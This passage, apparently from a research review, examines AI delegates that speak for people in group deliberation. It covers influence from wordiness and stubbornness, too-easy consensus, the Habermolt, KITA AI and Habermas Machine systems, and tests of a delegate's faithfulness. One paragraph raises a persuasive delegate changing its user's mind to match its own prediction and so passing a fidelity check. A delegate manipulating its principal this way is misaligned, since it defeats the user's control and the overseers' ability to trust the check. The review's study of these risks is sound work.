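Making a delegate wordy thus had more than half as much effect as having one at all. Telling it to use structured logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference. Exaggerating the person's figures worked no better than stating them honestly, and in the main experiment it worked less well. Among the models in that experiment, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. People who could pay for a better model, or who knew to ask for a stubborn delegate, would get more of what they wanted.

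Organisers could set a word limit and rotate the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because a delegate for someone with firm views ought to be firm. Users may also prefer stubborn delegates. In the human experiment, participants with less cooperative delegates viewed delegation more favourably compared with direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but nobody has tested whether this would make influence more equal.

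### When delegates agree too easily

Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because delegates had agreed too readily on written policies. All 1,000 earlier debates about rules for large groups of AI agents ended at the first opportunity because the delegates already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups where they had no delegate. Most of the policies had much in common, and 916 required human approval for some actions.

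This may be because language models tend to give similar answers, whoever they represent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates join discussions on their own, using stored information about their users. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that delegates wrote by themselves began with the same phrase. Such opinions averaged 0.745 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when the delegate had first interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that delegates can reach a consensus because they run on similar models, even if their users disagree.

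*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, from the United Nations University and partners in Singapore and South Africa, that simulates debates about policy. The system creates characters who represent groups with a stake in a policy, each with its own values. The characters then debate under strict rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a character who doesn't answer an objection concedes it. The final report sets out each position with its reasons and assesses it by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also presents any remaining disagreement as a result and explains how the characters differ.

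A minister could learn from this that farmers and fishermen want different things from a dam, and why, whereas a joint statement might hide the conflict behind a phrase about balance. But a language model invented these farmers and fishermen, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the results as a consultation. If the model leaves out a group at the start, no later stage can add it back. The Habermas Machine uses real people but pushes them towards agreement, while the disagreement that KITA AI preserves may not match that of real people. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, also keeps disagreement visible. It gives two AI characters the same evidence, has one respond to the other, and leaves the judgment to the public.

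### Who can check an interpreter

Suppose a delegate tells an office meeting that Emil would give up free snacks for a later lunch. Emil's agreement isn't enough to confirm that this is what he wants, as the Habermas Machine's results show. Participants reported no change in their views in 60.3% of rounds, but in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion. Both must have been true in at least 26.9% of rounds. In those rounds, the machine may have put people's views better than they had managed in five minutes, or they may have accepted a well-written paragraph that came close enough, as Wu's participants accepted answers they had rejected. The researchers also trained the machine on people's approval, which makes approval a weaker test of it, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up.

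A harder test is to have the delegate predict how Emil will rank several proposals, then let him rank them without seeing the prediction, so that he can't go along with it. The Habermas Machine already collects most of what this requires. But average accuracy can be high even when predictions are poor for some people. If the predictions are right 95% of the time for 900 people and 45% of the time for another 100, they are right 90% of the time overall, but less often than a coin toss would be for the smaller group. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

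Emil's ranking may also be mistaken, like Fred's request for box A. To test a claim about his informed preference, the delegate would have to predict what he will say after a month of later lunches. That test is possible for lunch, but not for a decision whose results he will never see. A persuasive delegate could also pass the test by changing Emil's mind to match its prediction.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different standard, under which a delegate is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person taking part. This standard focuses on errors that affect decisions, but in a single vote it can miss a serious one. If four colleagues support a plan and Emil opposes it, a delegate that votes for the plan on his behalf doesn't change the outcome. A fair test of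 a delegate would need many votes, including close ones.

Being able to correct or withdraw what his delegate has said protects Emil from the paternalism that Yudkowsky warned about, as long as he notices the error. On Habermolt, users can edit or withdraw their delegates' opinions at any time, and the group result then updates. The site sends each user a weekly email about the recent action most likely to misrepresent them. An AI judge selects this action by comparing what the delegate did with its stored notes about the user, so if the notes are wrong, the judge may miss the error. The email highlights only one action, while delegates had written about fifteen opinions each on average. People use delegates because they lack time, so they are unlikely to read the rest. If the group has already acted by the time a user corrects an error, the correction may not help.

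Publishing the reasons lets people other than Emil do some of the checking. A colleague could point out that the canteen can't open later, or that the delegate relied on something Emil said before he changed jobs. But outsiders can't tell whether a sensible reason is one Emil holds. The reason also may not explain how the system reached its conclusion. The Habermas Machine's reward model produces only scores, so somebody would have to write an explanation for them afterwards. Publishing people's reasons could also expose things they told the delegate in confidence.

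All of this gets harder as groups grow. Nobody can easily tell whether a statement summarising a thousand opinions includes some that the model made up. The 2026 paper proposes dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two further stages. Each resident could check the statement from their own table. But an objection shared by two people at every table, 200 residents in all, could still disappear at the first stage. Somebody comparing the hundred statements would notice the pattern only if the statements recorded the dissent.
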